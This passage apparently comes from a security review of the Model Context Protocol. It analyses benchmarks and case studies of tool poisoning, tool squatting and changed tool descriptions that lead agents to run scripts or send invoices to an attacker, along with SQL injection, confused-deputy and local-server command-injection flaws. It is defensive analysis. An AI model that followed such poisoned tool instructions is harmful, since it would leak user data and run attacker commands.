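| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

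Of the 28 combinations, 16 were safe, seven partial and five unsafe. The file attack was nearly the same as the one Invariant Labs had published seven months earlier, and it still worked on Cursor. Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions at all, and the other two checked them only partly.

The paper's summary does not fully match these results. Charoes Huang and colleagues give Claude Desktop an attack success rate of 0%, although one of its four results was partial. They name Cline as one of the two most secure clients, although it ran the remote script. Continue, Gemini CLI and Claude Code had no unsafe results. Cline and Cursor ran the script when "explicitly instructed", so it is unclear how much of that failure the tool description caused.

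Some of the differences between clients in the table may come from the models they used. Several used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much of their protection came from that model's refusal to follow suspicious instructions. Cursor used several models under its default setting, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Langflow used Claude Opus 4. The table also gives only one verdict for each combination, so it doesn't show how often a repeated attack would work.

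MCPTox, a larger benchmark that they summarise, tested agents using 20 models on 1,312 malicious cases based on 45 live MCP servers. The attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, and even the model that refused most often did so in fewer than 3% of cases. Those models are now old. The refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that newer ones resist better, but the two studies used different attacks.

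In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) compared the risks of four agent protocols, including MCP and A2A, and tested squatting without hidden instructions in an experiment on MCP. Two servers, one legitimate and one malicious, offered a payment tool with the same name. The researchers wrote a client that chose between them by fixed rules, and counted how often it sent a payment request to the wrong server in 100 trials.

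When the client chose the first tool on its list, the attacker received all 100 requests if listed first and none if listed second. When the client chose the tool whose description best matched the task, the attacker received all 100 if its description was more convincing than the legitimate server's and none if it was less convincing. When the attacker copied the legitimate description exactly, the client chose at random and sent the attacker 52 of the 100 requests.

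The experiment shows that a tool's name and description cannot reliably identify its provider. The figures do not estimate the risk in ordinary use, because a fixed rule gives the same result every time and 52 out of 100 is about what a coin toss would give. Anbiaee and colleagues propose tying each tool cryptographically to its provider. Narajala and colleagues' registry could also help, because it gives each approved tool a unique identifier. Listing the tools in one place would not be enough. In one version of the experiment, the client found both servers through a shared directory, and the attacker won whenever its file came first.

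### An approved tool that changes

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (June 2026) describes an attack much like the Data Aggregator example. A finance team uses an agent to process invoices and connects it to an outside company's MCP server that checks bank details. The team's service owner approves the server without a separate security review. An update later changes the tool's description but not its name or the summary shown to users. The new description includes instructions for the model to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to its next request, supposedly to help detect fraud.

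An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent gathers the invoices, which the analyst has permission to see, and sends the summary to the approved server. The server returns a plausible answer and passes the data to the attacker.

The data leaves through the approved tool itself, unlike in the Data Aggregator example. The agent needs no other route to the attacker, so blocking outside addresses would not help, and a just-in-time credential for the tool would permit the call. Comparing the new description with the registered one would catch the change before the model read it. If the client also checked each call against the registered list of inputs, it could reject the extra input carrying the invoices.

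Microsoft recommends reviewing changes to tool descriptions as carefully as changes to an agent's own instructions. It also advises companies to inspect outgoing calls for sensitive data and to require human approval for actions such as sharing financial records. It reports seeing these attacks in 2026 against a growing range of company agents, but does not say how many it saw or how many succeeded.

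## June 2025 onward: guidance for building and running MCP servers

A registry can control which tools an agent uses, but it does not secure the tools' code. In June 2025 the CSA published *A Primer on Model Context Protocol (MCP) Secure Implementation* (Huang and Chen, 2025), a programming guide that Huang wrote with Ying-Jung Chen of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Three months later Huang published a checklist for companies that run MCP servers.

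### A power-grid assistant

The primer's example is an assistant for people who operate an electricity grid. Its MCP server has three tools, which analyse demand, estimate the risk of equipment failure in given weather, and draw charts. All the data is simulated.

The published program would give the user an error on any question that needs a tool, because after running the tool, the client passes the result to a host function that the host code never defines. The client also runs every call without asking the user, although the primer later recommends confirmation for sensitive operations. That does little harm while the tools only read made-up data, but a developer who reused the code with tools that switch equipment on and off would have to add the confirmation.

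Between the code and the security analysis, the published text contains the words "Of course. I have analyzed the initial guide, the MAESTRO framework", followed by a plan for a new security section. This reads like a chatbot's reply and suggests that a language model drafted at least the security section. It is unclear how much Huang and Chen revised the draft, but nobody removed the reply before publication, so readers should check the examples before relying on them.

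### Four insecure tools

The security section sorts threats into MAESTRO's layers and illustrates them with four tools from a deliberately insecure server.

| Tool | Weakness | Recommended fix |
|---|---|---|
| `insert_record` | Pastes the caller's text into a database command | Send the text separately from the command |
| `execute_sql` | Runs any database command | Offer narrow tools for specific tasks |
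| `get_env_variable` | Returns any of the server's environment variables | Keep secrets in a vault, away from the model |
| `query_records` | Returns every record to every caller | Check what the caller may see |

Environment variables are settings that the operating system passes to a program, and they often include access keys. With `get_env_variable`, a user could get the company's OpenAI key by asking the assistant for it.

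The `insert_record` tool adds a name and an address to a table using SQL, the standard language for database commands. In the primer's example, an attacker enters a name that ends this command early and adds a second one that deletes the table. The attack would fail as described because the shortened command supplies one value for two columns, so the database would reject it. Even if the attacker corrected that mistake, the attack would still fail, because the tool calls a function in Python's sqlite3 library that raises an error if it receives two commands.

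An attacker could still exploit the flaw with a single command that makes the database copy a secret from another table into the new record, which `query_records` would then display. The recommended fix, a parameterized query, prevents this because the database receives the name as data and never interprets it as SQL. The fix would not help with `execute_sql`, where the caller supplies the whole command and could delete the table in one call.

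Huang and Chen recommend passing the user's identity with each `query_records` call but do not explain how. The identity should come from a credential the server can verify, because injected text could cause the model to fill in another user's name.

### Controls for server, host and client

Huang and Chen treat the server as the first line of defence, since it runs the code and holds the data. Besides the fixes in the table, they recommend checking the type, length and range of every input. They say the host should inspect the model's tool calls for suspicious patterns, allow only tools on an approved list, and hold risky actions, such as transferring funds, until the user confirms. The client should protect the user's session, display the confirmation request, and log all prompts, tool calls and results.

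The server's controls are the most dependable because they still work when an attacker has manipulated the model. Checking calls for suspicious patterns is less dependable because a call to delete a record looks the same whether it came from the user's request or from malicious instructions in a document. A list of approved tool names blocks unknown tools but, like the registry, can't detect rewritten descriptions without a separate check.

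The advice to log everything creates a risk, because the log would include any secret that a tool returns. Huang's September checklist lists this as an abuse case and recommends removing values labelled as tokens, keys or secrets from monitoring data. This would miss a key that appears in an ordinary sentence without a label.

### The September checklist

Huang (2025) wrote *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* for the architects and engineers who run these servers. Part of the article is for subscribers only, and the free part contains ten abuse cases, a network design and a list of controls.

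Most of the abuse cases are familiar from other software, such as a malicious package with nearly the same name as a real one, or a database account that gradually accumulates rights it does not need. Agents make some old problems worse, as when someone hides code in a spreadsheet cell and the MCP server passes the cell to a tool that runs it.

The most instructive case is a server that reuses one user's powerful token for another user. Suppose a company's MCP server has a token that can read every record in its customer database, and a salesperson asks for a colleague's customers. The server confirms that the salesperson is logged in, then queries the database with that token. The database accepts the token and returns records the salesperson has no right to see. Security engineers call such a server a "confused deputy" because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

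Huang recommends giving each outside service a token that works nowhere else. This would not solve the salesperson problem, because the powerful token is already used at the right service. His authorization policy is more relevant. It bases access on the user, the tool, the data requested and circumstances such as the time of day, and it denies any call that no rule permits. The server could also use a separate token for each user, so that the database enforced the limits too.

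The MCP specification in force at the time, Model Context Protocol (2025), banned a related practice called token passthrough. A server must reject tokens issued for other services, and it must not forward the client's token to an outside service. A server can follow both rules and still use a single database token with unrestricted access, so Huang's warning is a useful addition. The specification covers his case only through a general requirement to keep data from unauthorized people.

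Such leaks were already happening. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, cites a May 2025 incident at the software company Asana, in which poor separation between customers affected up to 1,000 businesses. The harm was of the kind Huang describes, though a shared token may not have been the cause.

### Zones and sandboxes

Huang divides the system into zones to limit how far an intruder can get. He says there are three zones but lists four: a control zone for keys, policies and monitoring, a zone for the MCP servers, a zone for running tools, and a zone for outside services. Each tool call runs in its own sandbox, an isolated environment that can contact only approved addresses and cannot reach the control zone. Huang prefers gVisor or Firecracker to ordinary Docker containers for these sandboxes. gVisor places a protective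 layer between the program and the operating system, and Firecracker runs each sandbox in its own small virtual machine.

In the spreadsheet example, the hidden code would still run, but it could not download more software from the attacker's website or read the company's key store. It could still misuse any credential the tool held for an approved service until that credential expired.

Huang's network rule that the control zone accept no inbound data is too strict to work as written, because the zone's monitoring system has to receive logs and its key store has to receive requests for credentials. A company would need narrow channels for both and would have to protect them against a compromised server.

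### Limits on tokens, inputs and requests

The checklist gives concrete numbers where much security advice says only "short" or "limited".

| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Cloud credentials in the tool zone | 5 minutes |
| Temporary database accounts | 15 minutes |
| Temporary Amazon cloud credentials | 60 minutes |
| Text in one input field | 8 kilobytes |
| Items in one list | 1,000 |
| Levels of nested data | 15 |
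| Requests from one user or agent | 100 a minute, in bursts of up to 20 |

Huang offers no measurements to support these values, and the five-minute rule conflicts with the 60 minutes for Amazon credentials. The values are best treated as starting points.

Huang's limit of 100 requests a minute would not prevent one of his own abuse cases, in which an attacker runs up a cloud bill by calling an expensive tool 10,000 times. The attacker could make those calls in an hour and 40 minutes. At $5 a call, Huang's example price, the bill would reach $50,000. The effective control is his separate spending limit, which cuts off the tool when the monthly budget runs out.

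In another abuse case, a malicious tool returns two megabytes of useless text per call and fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The 8-kilobyte limit applies to inputs, and the free part sets no limit on result size. Huang also proposes disabling a tool for five minutes when more than 10% of its calls fail. This contains faults, but an attacker could cause errors to make the tool unavailable to everyone.

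### No control for poisoned descriptions

The free part of the checklist lists tool descriptions as an asset to protect but includes no safeguard against poisoned ones. It recommends scanning the tools' files for JavaScript programming errors and rejecting inputs with many backticks, a punctuation mark common in code. Like the character filters in the A2A analyses, these measures would miss a malicious instruction in plain English.

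This gap is surprising because Huang had co-written the tool squatting paper five months earlier. A company that writes its own tool descriptions is at less risk of poisoning than one that connects to servers run by strangers, but that paper describes an attack by an insider, a disgruntled employee. The Coalition for Secure AI lists tool poisoning among seven threats specific to MCP, alongside 19 conventional ones. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, likewise concludes that authentication, authorization and input checks are still necessary but do not adequately address the new risks of AI agents.

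### Status 421 or 401

Huang advises answering anonymous requests with the HTTP status code 421 instead of 401, so that attackers cannot probe for valid user identifiers. Code 401 means that the client must authenticate, while 421 means that the request reached the wrong server, so this change would interfere with the normal way of logging in to an MCP server.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the sequence, which follows OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access through tokens:

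1. The client sends a request without a token.
2. The server answers with 401 and the address of a file about its login arrangements.
3. The client reads the file to find the authorization server, which handles logins and issues tokens.
4. The client opens a browser, where the user logs in and approves the access.
5. The client obtains a token and repeats its request with it.

The Agentic AI Foundation calls the part of the 401 response that carries the file's address "the hinge of the whole cold start". When Huang published his checklist, MCP required servers that used its authorization rules to include that address. Since November 2025, servers have been able to leave it out if the file is in a standard location. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), the client still looks there after receiving a 401, so a standard client that received a 421 instead would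 have no signal to begin the login.

The change would also bring little benefit. An anonymous request does not identify a user, so a uniform 401 reveals nothing about which users exist. Returning 421 would do less damage where every client is a program that already holds a certificate, a setup the checklist also supports. But Huang recommends OAuth for human users, and in MCP an OAuth login normally starts with a 401.

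The login sequence creates another risk because a malicious server can put an internal network address in its 401 response. A client running in a company's cloud might fetch that address and expose cloud credentials. MCP's *Security Best Practices* advises clients to require encrypted connections and block private addresses. In Huang's first abuse case, an attacker uses the same attack on the server, tricking it into contacting the cloud provider's internal credential service. His list of approved outgoing addresses would help in both cases.

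### The July 2026 authorization rules

The MCP revision that took effect on 28 July 2026 made six changes to authorization. Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that they apply established OAuth practice and introduce no fundamentally new concepts.

The most important change for security addresses the mix-up attack. One client may use many MCP servers that rely on different authorization servers. An attacker who controls one authorization server could trick the client into sending it a login code issued by an honest one, and then try to exchange the code for a token. The client must now record which authorization server it expects and compare that with the name in the response. If they differ, it must not send the code anywhere. The client is still allowed to proceed if the response contains no name and the authorization server never announced that it would supply one.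 The MCP project expects a later version to close this gap.

Huang's ten abuse cases do not include this attack, but his advice on tokens agrees with the current rules. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens, without giving a specific lifetime, and requires each server to reject tokens issued for other servers. The July rules do not remove the confused-deputy problem in Huang's checklist, because the server's developer must still decide which records each user may see.

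The revision also changes how developers should apply the primer's advice on protecting sessions. MCP no longer has session identifiers for an attacker to steal. A server that needs to remember a shopping basket can instead give the model a basket number to include in later calls. The server should check that the basket belongs to the user whose token came with the request, because otherwise anyone who learned the number might open it.

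Authorization remains optional in MCP, and the rules for it apply to servers reached over the web. Local servers that use STDIO, a direct channel between two programs on the same machine, are supposed to get their credentials from environment variables.

### Commands that start local servers

A host starts a local STDIO server by running a command from its configuration. In April 2026, OX Security reported in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that many applications let outsiders choose this command. Some had a web page for adding MCP servers and ran whatever command a visitor entered. In the code editor Windsurf, hostile text could make the agent change the configuration, and the new command then ran without the user's approval.

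OX Security ran commands on six live platforms and initially listed ten entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, which is strong evidence of a real problem. Its estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable installations is less certain. Its figure of more than 150 million downloads does not measure exposure, because one user can download the software repeatedly and many programs never accept commands from outsiders.

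According to OX Security, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", declined to change the protocol, and said developers were responsible for checking the input. The official MCP guidance similarly describes STDIO as "not inherently vulnerable", but it requires clients that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the full command and get the user's approval. It also recommends running the server in a sandbox.

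Anthropic is right that a host must run some command to start a local server. The danger comes from letting a stranger choose that command, and so many developers have made this mistake that safer defaults in the official software would probably help more than further warnings.

OX Security suggests that the official software run only commands from an approved list or from a manifest, a file that declares them in advance. A simple list can be bypassed, and OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes how its researchers did this in two products by using the allowed programs to run other commands. A manifest that fixed the entire command would be stronger. Projects would be protected only after installing the update, not "instantly" as the company suggests.

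Huang's threat lists covered this risk only in general terms. The primer mentions flaws in MCP libraries and warns against tools that run operating-system commands. The checklist includes malicious packages and injected text that leads to code execution. Neither the primer nor the free part of the checklist identifies the command that starts a local server as a point of attack, although researchers had been reporting individual cases since 2025.

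The primer's sample client starts its server this way, running whichever Python or Node.js script the user names. That is reasonable when users choose a script on their own machine, but Huang and Chen do not warn developers against accepting the script's name from a web form or a model. Huang's sandboxing advice would have limited the damage if developers had also applied it to the applications that start MCP servers.
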